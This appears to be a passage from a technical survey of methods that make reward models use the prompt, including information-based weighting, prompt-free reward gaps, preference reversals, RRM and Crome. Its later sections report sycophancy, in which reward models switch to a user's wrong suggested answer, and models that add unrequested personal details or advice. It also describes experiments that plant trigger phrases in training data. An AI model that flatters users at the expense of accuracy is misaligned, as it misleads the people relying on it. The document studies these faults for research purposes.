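This adapts pointwise usable information, a measure that *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced to find out how hard individual examples are for a given kind of model. In the paper's example of what "usable" means, encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, but a model that can't decrypt the text can no longer use that information. The paper's baseline model sees no input, so it learns only how common each label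 is. A baseline that sees the responses requires a conditional version of the measure, which *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses to test how much an input adds beyond one of its own features.

The average of the measure over many pairs estimates how much the preferences depend on the prompt. The exact value is zero if each response pair occurs with only one prompt, but the estimate can be above zero because a responses-only model can't have memorized the preference for a pair it wasn't trained on.

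The value for a single pair is noisy because it depends on one label. Suppose one label in ten on the blue-sky pair is wrong. A correct label gives 0.85 bits, but a wrong one gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average, 0.53 bits, is the pair's true context dependence. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the lowest values in a grammar dataset were mislabelled. The values also depend on the model. Across models, they correlated above 0.80 on a language-inference dataset, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset.

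To use the measure in training, a developer could set the weight wᵢ of the context term to the number of bits, counting negative values as zero. The blue-sky pair would then get about 26 times as much weight as the gibberish pair. The models must not have trained on the pairs they score, so the developer might split the data into five parts, train both models on four parts to score the fifth, and repeat this for each part, which takes ten training runs. Small models may be good enough. Zhang and colleagues did most of their experiments with T5-base, a small language model by current standards.

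Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of this idea. They found that a difference in length between the responses is a common artifact in preference datasets. They then filtered preference examples by pointwise information before training a language model on them, and report that the model improved. This result doesn't settle whether weighting a context term would work, because a filter removes some examples from training, while the weighting would leave each example's Bradley–Terry loss in place.

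The measure would probably understate prompt dependence for poems written to a constraint, such as Lambert's about the goldfish. If the poem that meets the constraint always wins in the dataset, the responses-only model might give it 0.9 without the prompt. The measured value would then be close to zero, even though a user who never asked for the constraint would prefer the other poem. The measure reflects what the prompt adds in a particular dataset, which can be much less than the preference would change under other prompts.

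### Splitting the reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues need no second model. For each pair, they estimate how much of the reward gap the model would give whatever the prompt, and call this the prompt-free gap. It is the number d that solves

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − d) = 1/2

where gap(x) is the reward gap between the two responses under prompt x, and the average covers prompts that could have come with these responses. Subtracting d from the gap under a given prompt leaves the prompt-related gap. The equation requires that, averaged over prompts, the prompt-related gap favours neither response.

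Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the model gives gaps of 3 and 1. The left side of the equation falls as d rises, so a binary search finds the answer. If the gap can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, the search goes as follows:

| Guess for d | σ(3 − d) | σ(1 − d) | Average | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 | Try a higher d |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 | Try a lower d |
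| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Stop |

The prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. The model prefers the same response under both prompts, but one prompt strengthens that preference and the other weakens it.

Here d equals the average gap, but this isn't true in general. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response scores a million points higher than the other under 0.1 percent of prompts and 1 point lower under the rest. The average gap is about +1,000, although the other response is better under nearly every prompt. The equation gives a d of about −1, because the sigmoid limits how much any one prompt can contribute.

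The equation is derived from conditions on information. The preference implied by the prompt-related gap must share no information with the model's prompt-free preference, and the prompt-free gap must carry no information from the prompt. An absurd solution also meets these conditions, with a prompt-related gap of plus infinity and a prompt-free gap of minus infinity, because both preferences are then constant. A further requirement, that the prompt-related preference be as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset, rules this solution out. The solution of the equation is proven to satisfy all of these requirements.

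The calculation needs other prompts for each pair. If a language model whose weights are available wrote the responses, its probabilities can be used to calculate how likely each prompt is to have produced them. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly drawn prompts. With p at one half, a pair whose gap is 3 under its own prompt and 1 under each random prompt has a prompt-free gap of 2, as in the table. With p at 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Most random prompts don't suit the responses, and as in the prompt-swap test, the correct gap between two off-topic responses is unclear.

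### Training first on small prompt-free gaps

The training method leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged and only chooses which pairs to use at each step:

1. The program draws a pair and computes its prompt-free gap, chosen minus rejected.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, the pair joins the next batch. Otherwise it goes back into the pool, a limited number of times.
3. When the batch is full, the program updates the reward model.
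4. It sorts the recent prompt-free gaps into a low and a high cluster, and moves the threshold part of the way towards the boundary between them.

Pairs below the threshold include those with negative gaps, where the model favours the rejected response whatever the prompt. If the model has learned to favour length, pairs in which the shorter response won have negative gaps, so they go into training while many of the others wait. Preference reversals are treated similarly. If the gaps of 3 and 1 belong to a reversal, the prompt-free gap is +2 on the side the model gets right and −2 on the side it gets wrong, so the side it gets wrong goes into training first.

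Mao and colleagues first tried this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and their length-biased dataset. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6 percent with ordinary training to 55.8 percent with their method. Accuracy rose from 78.0 to 86.8 percent on chat and from 36.4 to 45.1 percent on safety, where it was still below chance.

In another test, they added reversals to SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. They copied a pair, swapped the labels, and added a request to the prompt that made the originally rejected response the better answer. If the longer response had won, they requested one as short as possible, and if the shorter had won, one as long as possible. A model trained on the original pairs alone scored 52.0 percent on RewardBench. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4 percent, and prioritized training on it gave 51.6 percent.

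The method therefore prevented nearly all of the damage that the conflicting labels had done to the original preferences. The result is weaker evidence that the model learned when each label applies. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model obeys the added length requests, and Mao and colleagues attribute the result to their method favouring the original pairs, which are harder to learn.

The main experiments used larger models and ordinary data, either 300,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets or SHP alone. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

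| Model and data | Standard | RRM | Prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion, mixture | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, mixture | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, 7 billion, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The RRM figures come from the paper's own rerun of that method. Each number is a mean of three runs, and the spread between runs is mostly 0.01 to 0.03, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement also held when the reward models trained on SHP picked the best of 32 answers. The length-corrected win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 35.8 percent with standard training, 41.1 percent with RRM and 44.7 percent with prioritized training.

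It is less clear how much of this comes from better use of the prompt. For the Llama model trained on the mixture, accuracy rose by 14 points on safety, 11 on reasoning and 9 on hard chat. Hard chat is the most relevant category because it includes pairs in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different instruction.

Part of the gain might come from spending more training on hard examples. A control could select pairs by their whole reward gap, as the method does when p is 1. The published comparisons with standard training and RRM don't include this control.

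### Current bias and true dependence

The prompt-free gap describes the reward model at one moment in training, not whether people's preferences depend on the prompt. Early in training, the gap may be near zero both for a pair that sets fluent text against gibberish and for the blue-sky pair, so both go into the batch. Later, the gibberish pair has a wide prompt-free gap and stays in the pool. Mao and colleagues call such a gap a prejudice, but here the preference is correct. Leaving the pair out does little harm, because the Bradley–Terry loss has only a small gradient on a pair with a wide gap.

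Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If a labeller mistakenly marks the gibberish as chosen, a competent reward model gives that pair a prompt-free gap of, say, −5. The method then prioritizes the pair, and the loss pushes on it with 99 percent of its maximum strength. A negative gap can come from a biased model or a wrong label, and the method treats both the same way.

The calculation also assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested an artificial reward that multiplied a length factor by a quality factor instead. Most of the pairs in which the shorter response had won still got the smaller prompt-free gaps, so the selection remained useful even though the calculated values were wrong.

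### Writing the reversals

Developers can avoid estimating how much each preference depends on the prompt by creating pairs whose labels are impossible to predict without it. Pitis and colleagues do this with preference reversals, in which each pair of responses comes with two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The better response depends on whether the user is writing for a nutrition class or a business competition.

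GPT-4 Turbo wrote these examples. Pitis and colleagues started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer, and asked the model to invent two criteria and two good responses for each, with each response better under a different criterion. The model then turned each criterion into a scenario that implies the criterion without stating it. After each stage, it checked the results against a list of requirements and rejected those that failed. About 11,000 prompts remained, and 1,000 of them became the test set. The researchers judged 100 examples of each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97 percent of the labels for criteria and 95 percent for scenarios.

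They then continued training Mistral RM, an existing seven-billion-parameter reward model, on about 20,000 of these examples and 13,333 ordinary preference pairs. For each reversal, they picked one of its two sides at random, separately for criteria and scenarios. The same two responses could therefore appear twice with the same label, and a model could memorize that label. But because the sides were chosen at random, no general feature of the responses, such as length, could predict the labels.

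The table compares this model with Mistral RM before the training, a version trained on 40,000 pairs that come with criteria but whose preferences rarely reverse, and GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows results on a test by other researchers in which the system prompt determines which of two responses is better.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
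| Trained on criteria that seldom reverse | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Trained on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The criteria and scenarios come from the same process as the training data, which favours the model trained on reversals. On the system prompts, which come from a different process, showing the model a criterion with each pair lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, while training on reversals raised it by 10.8. When the better response would usually win under any criterion, the model can usually pick it without using the criterion, so adding context to the training data achieves little.

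Reversals teach the model to use a stated purpose or standard and ignore the two responses' general appeal. The model stayed about as accurate on ordinary comparisons. Without added context, its accuracy rose from 81.8 to 83.8 percent on RewardBench and fell from 77.6 to 77.2 percent on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The ordinary pairs in the training mix probably helped maintain this accuracy.

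The training also carried over to user profiles. Pitis and colleagues wrote five profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it relabel the test set as each user would. With the profile in the prompt, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 70.7 to 80.3 percent. When GPT-4 Turbo had to infer the profile from 32 of the user's choices, the trained model reached 76.2 percent, compared with 52.8 percent with no profile.

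The trained model only partly followed a more unusual instruction, in which the researchers said they wanted examples of bad answers and that poor responses should get high ratings. A model that followed this instruction would almost always disagree with the original labels. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, Mistral RM agreed with the labels 64.8 percent of the time and the trained version 51.8 percent, so the training had removed most of the old preference without reversing it. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 39.3 percent, but was also far from fully following the instruction.

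Pitis and colleagues note that their data are synthetic, mostly English and limited to single-turn conversations, and that the preferences are fairly easy to judge once the context is known. Real users rarely explain what they want this clearly.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* makes its extra examples from the preference data alone. For each prompt, the method takes the two original responses and four more from two other randomly chosen examples. The six responses form 15 pairs, which it labels by three rules:

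- The original pair keeps its label.
- In the eight pairs with one original and one borrowed response, the original response wins.
- The six pairs of borrowed responses are ties.

The eight mixed pairs are, in effect, crude preference reversals that need no labeller. A pancake recipe beats a summary about glaciers when the user asks for pancakes, and loses when the user asks for the summary. Some rejected responses won under their own prompts with the help of their length and formatting, so these features predict the labels less well.

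The method added 14 examples for each original one, and most were too easy to be useful. The researchers therefore took a random half of the added examples and kept those on which a standard reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. With the 700,000 original pairs, this made 2.4 million training examples. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to read the prompt with both responses and pick one, so it doesn't score each response separately.

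| Part of RewardBench | Standard | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The 14-point gain on hard chat is what one would expect if the model's scores had started to depend on whether a response fits its prompt. The researchers suggest that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and coding, where RRM did worse.

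The chosen response was longer in about 60 percent of the original pairs. When the standard model selected the best of eight answers, its selections averaged 3,072 characters, while RRM's averaged 1,770. The win rate corrected for length rose from 36.9 to 47.7 percent. In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses before training. The standard model learned to select answers with this phrase, and RRM was less affected.

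*RRM* includes a proof that training on the extended data removes the influence of such features, but the labels don't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to any response that is on topic, plus a bonus for length, and gives 0 to everything else. It satisfies the rules for all 14 new pairs and still prefers the longer response whenever both are on topic. The results on length suggest that the trained model didn't learn this, or at least not fully. The new pairs teach the model to use the topic of the prompt, but they don't cover finer requirements, such as whether the reader is a child.

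The ties contributed little. Without them, a language model trained on RRM's choices had a length-corrected win rate of 51.7 percent instead of 52.5, and did slightly better on another benchmark.

The rule for mixed pairs can also produce bad labels when the rejected response is not an acceptable answer to its own prompt. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the rejected response explains how, the rule ranks that explanation above a refusal taken from another example. This may be one reason why RRM's safety results improved in the original experiments but fell by almost nine points when Lu and colleagues adapted the method to their setup.

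Mao and colleagues object that RRM updates the model on mismatched prompts and responses, which can disturb the preferences it learned from people. Their method uses mismatched prompts only to measure the model's bias, and updates the model only on human-labelled pairs. Their method was more accurate in their rerun, which is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it, since the two methods also differ in other ways.

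### Ties under unrelated questions

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) keeps RRM's ties but replaces its mixed pairs with edited responses. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite a response so that it is better or worse in one of them. The better version becomes the chosen response. For the ties, Crome moves two responses to an unrelated question, where neither is useful. As in RRM, a filter keeps the new examples on which a standard reward model is wrong or unsure.

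The loss for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

which is smallest when the gap is zero. (The printed formula for the whole loss subtracts this term, which would reward wide gaps. This must be a slip, since the text says that the term pushes the gap towards zero.)

A response-only model can't fit these ties well, because the same two responses have a clear winner under their own question. If it is trained on the pair once with each question, its loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1, which gives the chosen response a 75 percent probability under both questions. A model that uses the question can assign a wide gap under the responses' own question and no gap under the other, which lowers the total loss from 1.12 to about 0.69. The ties train the model to ignore differences between responses when the question makes them irrelevant.

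The edited pairs teach the model to use qualities such as accuracy, many of which are good under almost any prompt, so Crome is only partly a method for making rewards depend on the prompt.

Srivastava and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with edits by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are average RewardBench accuracies for reward models that output a score:

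| Base model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. With the largest model, Crome's accuracy was 84.1 percent on safety, compared with 73.1 for RRM, but 65.8 percent on hard chat, compared with 69.2 for RRM. Crome also trailed RRM on hard chat with both Qwen models, the one that outputs scores and the one that judges pairs. Training on RRM's borrowed responses seems to work at least as well as training on Crome's edited ones when fitting the exact instruction matters most.

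Crome was also more robust to changes that don't affect the meaning, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. With the largest model judging pairs, it beat RRM and the standard model on 21 of 23 such changes.

In an ablation of Crome, training on only the edited pairs did worse than adding any of the tested kinds of tie. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while ties between a good response and a weak one rewritten to match the good one's content gave the best results on the reworded test. The ties probably matter more in Crome than in RRM because Crome has no mixed pairs, so the ties are its only examples with a mismatched prompt.

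### What selection costs

The methods require extra computation at different stages. Weighting by usable information requires training two extra models several times. The method of Mao and colleagues needs no extra model, but it must score both responses under every sampled prompt, so with ten prompts each pair takes 20 scores instead of 2. Their training runs still finished within 12 hours on eight graphics processors. RRM requires training a standard model for filtering and then a final model on more than three times as much data. Reversals and Crome's edits require many calls to a strong language model, although developers can reuse the resulting dataset.

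Labels from a language model reflect its assumptions about what people want. Pitis and colleagues checked 200 examples themselves. Their check supports the claim that the labels are right for the contexts as written, but it doesn't show that real users in those situations would agree. Only about a quarter of the starting prompts remained, and these may overrepresent cases where the context makes the answer obvious.

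The quality of the language model matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM among the largest pairwise judges fell by about half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge, which seems fair.

Any procedure that sorts pairs will misclassify some. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 preferences depend on the prompt, and a classifier finds 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the rest. It selects 8,000 pairs correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so more than half of the context pressure is applied to the wrong pairs. Uniform pressure would have been applied to all 90,000 pairs that don't depend on the prompt, so even this mediocre classifier removes nine tenths of the misdirected pressure, though it misses 2,000 pairs that needed it. If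 half of all preferences depend on the prompt, which Pitis and colleagues think plausible, the same classifier selects 40,000 pairs correctly and only 5,000 wrongly.

The missed pairs may do more damage than you would expect from these numbers, because the errors are unlikely to be random. A responses-only model misses dependence where the dataset shows only one side of it, as with the constrained poems. A language model asked to imagine another prompt will probably miss the needs of unusual users. Training then applies only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to those preferences.

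## When does a reward model come to use irrelevant context?

The Bradley–Terry loss gives some protection when training pushes a reward model to use the prompt on pairs where the prompt hardly affects which response is better, such as fluent text and gibberish. The loss penalizes predictions that vary for no reason, but how much this helps depends on whether training includes the same responses under different prompts, which it usually doesn't.

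### What needless variation costs

Take a pair for which people prefer response A 80 percent of the time, whatever the prompt. If a reward model gives A a probability q of being preferred, its expected loss is

−0.8 × log q − 0.2 × log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.500 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A second model predicts 0.9 under half of the prompts and 0.7 under the other half. Its average prediction is still 0.8, but its losses are 0.545 and 0.526, which average 0.535. Varying the prediction with the prompt therefore raises the average loss by 0.035 nats.

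If the true preference doesn't vary with the prompt, replacing a reward model's varying predictions with their average lowers the expected loss. This is because the loss is convex, so the average of the losses at two different predictions is higher than the loss at their average. The loss falls even if the average is wrong. For example, if the correct prediction is 0.8 and the model's predictions vary around an average of 0.6, always predicting 0.6 would lower the expected loss.

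The loss is also convex in the reward gap, but how much it penalizes variation in the gap depends on how one-sided the preference is. If the gap is 1 point too wide under half of the prompts and 1 point too narrow under the rest, the expected loss rises by 0.080 nats on the pair above, but by only 0.005 on a pair where A wins 99 percent of the time. So the loss penalizes this variation least on pairs where the prompt matters least, such as fluent text and gibberish. The model is unlikely to reverse its ranking of such a pair, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward, which can drift with little increase in the loss.

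### Pairs that come with one prompt

The calculation assumes that the same pair appears under many prompts in training, but in ordinary preference data each pair appears with only one prompt. If a pair appears only with prompt x, its loss depends only on the model's prediction under x. The model could give A a probability of 0.8 under x and 0.1 under another prompt, and its loss on this pair would still be 0.500.

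A reward model applies the same learned patterns to many pairs, which limits its use of irrelevant context. Suppose 1,000 prompts in the training data begin with "I'm a nurse", and the user's job has no bearing on any of the preferences. If the phrase makes the reward model favour longer responses by an extra half point, its predictions for these pairs get worse on average, and training will tend to remove the effect, even if no pair occurs twice.

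Training teaches a reward model to ignore an irrelevant phrase, such as "I'm a nurse", only if the phrase is common in the training data and unrelated to the labels there. If the phrase occurs three times in 160,000 prompts, training hardly changes how the model uses it. If the nurses in the dataset happened to prefer longer responses, training encourages the model to use the phrase. The models that misused user histories had probably learned a coincidental pattern like this.

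A reward model can therefore learn to use irrelevant context without any context pressure. Context pressure increases this risk if it rewards the model for variation that the preference data neither support nor contradict.

### The case for uniform pressure

Uniform pressure is defensible because the developer can keep its coefficient λ small, the preference loss penalises any variation that makes predictions worse, and reward models trained this way do better on benchmarks.

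The first two points hold up well when the data contain several prompts for each pair. Suppose the extra term lowers the training loss by λ × s when the model moves the reward gap up by s under half of the prompts and down by s under the other half. On the pair with the 80 percent preference, this movement raises the preference loss by about 0.08 × s² nats. The total loss is lowest at s = 6.25 × λ, so with λ = 0.01 the gap moves by only 0.06, which is too little to notice.

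If the pair comes with only one prompt, moving the gap under a different prompt does not raise the preference loss, so there is no such balance. Even a tiny coefficient λ then favours moving the gap further and further. A small λ slows this drift, which helps when training lasts for a single pass, and patterns shared between pairs also limit it. But the preference loss does not constrain behaviour that the preference data never test. A prompt-swap term has this problem whenever the false prompt suits the response as well as the true one does.

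The risk of using irrelevant context also depends on what the term rewards. DARM's quantity rises directly when scores vary with the prompt. AttnRM rewards only attention, and its verifier leaves out text it classifies as irrelevant. The convexity argument is a weaker objection to AttnRM because the model can get the full bonus without varying its rewards needlessly.

The benchmark results, such as AttnRM's gain of about two points, are evidence that uniform pressure doesn't mostly teach reward models to respond to irrelevant text. If it did, we would expect accuracy to fall.

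However, a gain in accuracy is a net figure. A two-point gain could mean that 3 percent of verdicts became right and 1 percent became wrong, or that 12 percent became right and 10 percent became wrong. CARP's accuracy, for example, rose overall but fell on safety, despite its threshold for refusals. And a benchmark that gives each pair only one prompt can't show whether an irrelevant change to that prompt would change the verdict. The defence gives fair grounds to think that moderate uniform pressure does more good than harm on pairs like those in the benchmarks, but little evidence of how the rewards behave when the prompt contains irrelevant details.

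### Agreement with the user

The user's opinion is often irrelevant to which answer is best. If a user asks for a film to suit their taste, their stated opinions should affect which answer scores highest. But if a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney", the right answer is still Canberra. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy.

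Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether a suggested answer in the user's message affects the scores given by five public reward models. They used questions from four collections covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message, sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect, and scored the answers again.

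| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The ideal figures are 0 and 100 percent. Every model had judged all of its questions correctly before the suggestion appeared, so even the best model switched to the user's mistake about a quarter of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped a leading benchmark for reward models when Fein and colleagues ran the test, had a figure of 30.8 percent.

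The last column helps in interpreting the one before it, because a correct suggestion gives a model no reason to change its verdict. The AllenAI model almost never changed its verdict in that case, so its 58.3 percent is probably nearly all agreement with wrong suggestions. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, switched away from the correct answer on 40 percent of its questions even when the user had suggested that answer. Any added sentence seems to disturb its judgments, which may explain some of its agreement with wrong suggestions.

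Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the fault from the trained models. They looked for a direction in a model's internal states that separates responses that agree with the user from others, and subtracted it before the model computed the reward. The same technique reduced biases about length and expressions of doubt, but they couldn't use it to reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or making the models worse in some other way. This isn't surprising, because users are often right, so a good answer often agrees with them.

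As far as the study reports, none of the five models was trained with context pressure, so the table doesn't show whether pressure makes sycophancy worse. It easily could, because a stated opinion is part of the prompt, usually appears close to the question, and shares its key words with one of the two responses. A method that rewards links between prompt and response could reward that overlap, and a verifier asked which text bears on the responses might well mark the opinion as relevant.

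### What DIR's sycophancy test measures

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, take the opposite approach from context pressure. Their method, DIR, *removes* information from the reward model. The developer names a bias and labels each training pair for it, for example by whether the chosen response is the longer one. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. The reward model then trains on the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times

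(average log-probability of each pair's own label) − (average log-probability of labels taken from the whole batch)

where the probabilities come from the classifier. If the internal states carry no information about the bias, the classifier can't tell a pair's own label from anyone else's, and the difference is zero. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the bias, but the text describes a reduction.) The classifier and the reward model take turns to train, so the classifier stays accurate as the states change.

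To test DIR on sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. They varied the share of pairs with the phrase and how often it appeared in the chosen response. They measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to every rejected response. These are the results when 80 percent of the training pairs contained the phrase. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the reward model's internal states without targeting a particular bias.

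| Phrase on the chosen response | Method | Ordinary test | Phrase on rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Standard | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 70% of the time | InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| 70% of the time | DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 30% of the time | Standard | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 30% of the time | InfoRM | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| 30% of the time | DIR | 88.0% | 92.2% |

When the phrase usually marked the chosen response, the standard model lost 6.7 points in the adversarial test and DIR lost 1.0. When it usually marked the rejected response, the standard model learned to give lower rewards to responses containing it and gained 8.4 points, while DIR gained 4.2. A model that ignored the phrase would have scored the same on both tests, so DIR reduced the use of the phrase in both cases but did not eliminate it. But when the phrase appeared in 20 percent of pairs, mostly on the chosen response,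 DIR lost slightly more than the standard model (2.4 points versus 2.1).

Li and colleagues do not mention checking whether the user had claimed anything before they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." It is therefore a response-only shortcut, like length or the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in the *RRM* experiments. A reward model could learn to reward "Yes, you are right." without using the prompt. Using the prompt would help the model avoid this shortcut, because the prompt would often show that the user had made no claim.

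A reward model can show the agreement that Fein and colleagues measured only if it reads the prompt. Context pressure may therefore have opposite effects on the two tests, though both are described as measuring sycophancy. Using the prompt more should make the model favor a stock phrase less, but it could make the model favor the user's wrong guess more.

DIR could in principle target agreement too, if someone labelled which response agrees with the user's stated view. But its extra term would discourage the model from representing agreement even for questions of taste, where the user wants agreement.

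### Repeating the prompt's words

A reward model can also use the prompt too crudely, by rewarding responses that repeat the prompt's words. Methods that reward a match between response and prompt could encourage this, because shared words are the easiest kind of match to detect. Similarly, language inference models tended to treat one sentence as implying another when the two had many words in common.

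The evidence that reward models use irrelevant context is weak. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. It split the pairs in RewardBench by whether the preferred or the dispreferred response had the higher share. A reward model that favors responses that repeat the prompt should be more accurate on the first group.

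| Reward model | Preferred response repeats more | Preferred response repeats less |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| INF, 70 billion | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The differences are small and don't all go in the same direction. For comparison, FsfairX was 17 points more accurate when the preferred response was the longer one. Length may also explain FsfairX's odd result on repetition. Because the measure divides by response length, short responses tend to have a higher share of repeated words, and a model that gives short responses lower scores will seem to penalize repetition. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from FsfairX's scores, its accuracy rose to 86.7 and 86.0 percent on the two groups, and the difference changed sign.

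Shinoda and colleagues also had the three models pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. In 55 to 56 percent of cases, the best answer had a higher share of words repeated from the prompt than the worst. This slight preference isn't necessarily an error, since an answer that stays on topic will use some of the prompt's words.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared reward models' scores for responses in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The models gave higher scores to responses in White Mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language, where matching the prompt's dialect might be appropriate. Their fixed preference for White Mainstream English outweighed any tendency to reward similarity to the prompt.

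All of these models were trained in the ordinary way, and the evidence on neglect suggests that such models use the prompt too little. A model trained to use the prompt more could behave differently. CARP is the method most worth checking for use of irrelevant context, because its measure probably favours repetition.

### Profiles with no bearing on the question

A user's profile can affect which of two travel plans is better, but rarely which of two definitions of "liquidity" is better. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how language models use a profile when the question doesn't call for it. Some add a remark about the user's job or mood to an ordinary definition. Others turn the definition into a personal advice guide, or follow a correct answer with unrequested suggestions about mental health or careers.

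Part of the influence of irrelevant context arises while the model writes its answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who has a moody cat and whose stored preferences mention a lively home and frequent small reunions. The stored preferences made words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more likely to appear in the answer, from a probability of almost zero without them. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chat systems with memory, reports that models paid more attention per token to retrieved memories than to the user's question, and that the systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant.

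These studies examined models that write answers, but a reward model could learn from its training data to reward the same behaviour. In personalization data, the chosen response typically suits the profile and the rejected response doesn't. SyRuP builds its training pairs this way for system prompts. A reward model can fit such data by learning to prefer responses that use details from the profile. If the data contain no questions to which the profile is irrelevant, the loss doesn't correct this preference.

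Even preference reversals have this weakness, because the added context decides the label in every reversal. A model trained only on them would see no examples of context it should ignore.

Some developers have already had to guard against the use of irrelevant context. The scoring rules in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) award up to 5 points for useful personal details. They deduct 2 points for forcing unrelated details into an answer, 3 to 5 for piling up irrelevant ones, and only 1 for leaving out personal information that the answer needed.

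It is harder to find out how much a profile sways a judge that doesn't need it. *UXBench Pro* (2026) comes closest. Its evaluator compared a response written with the user's profile to one written without it. The evaluator preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5 percent of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8 percent when it saw the true profile, a shift of 7.7 points. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57 percent of that shift.

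*UXBench Pro* takes this as a sign that the match between user and profile matters, and most of the shift seems to come from that match. But 43 percent of the shift, about 3.3 points, remained when the profile was scrambled and no longer described the user properly. Scrambling may have left some accurate details in place, in which case irrelevant context accounts for less of the shift.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the same thing in models that write answers by giving them one person's profile with another person's questions. It measured how often the models agreed when they shouldn't have. The wrong person's profile raised this rate by an average of 0.35 percentage points, which could be chance, although the rate rose for some models and fell for others. The right person's profile raised it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question. On factual questions,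 it rose 5.15 points from 16.57 percent.

So including a profile did little harm by itself there. The harm came from profiles that matched the question's author but had no bearing on the facts. A relevance filter that checked only whether the profile was about the right topic or person would not remove them.

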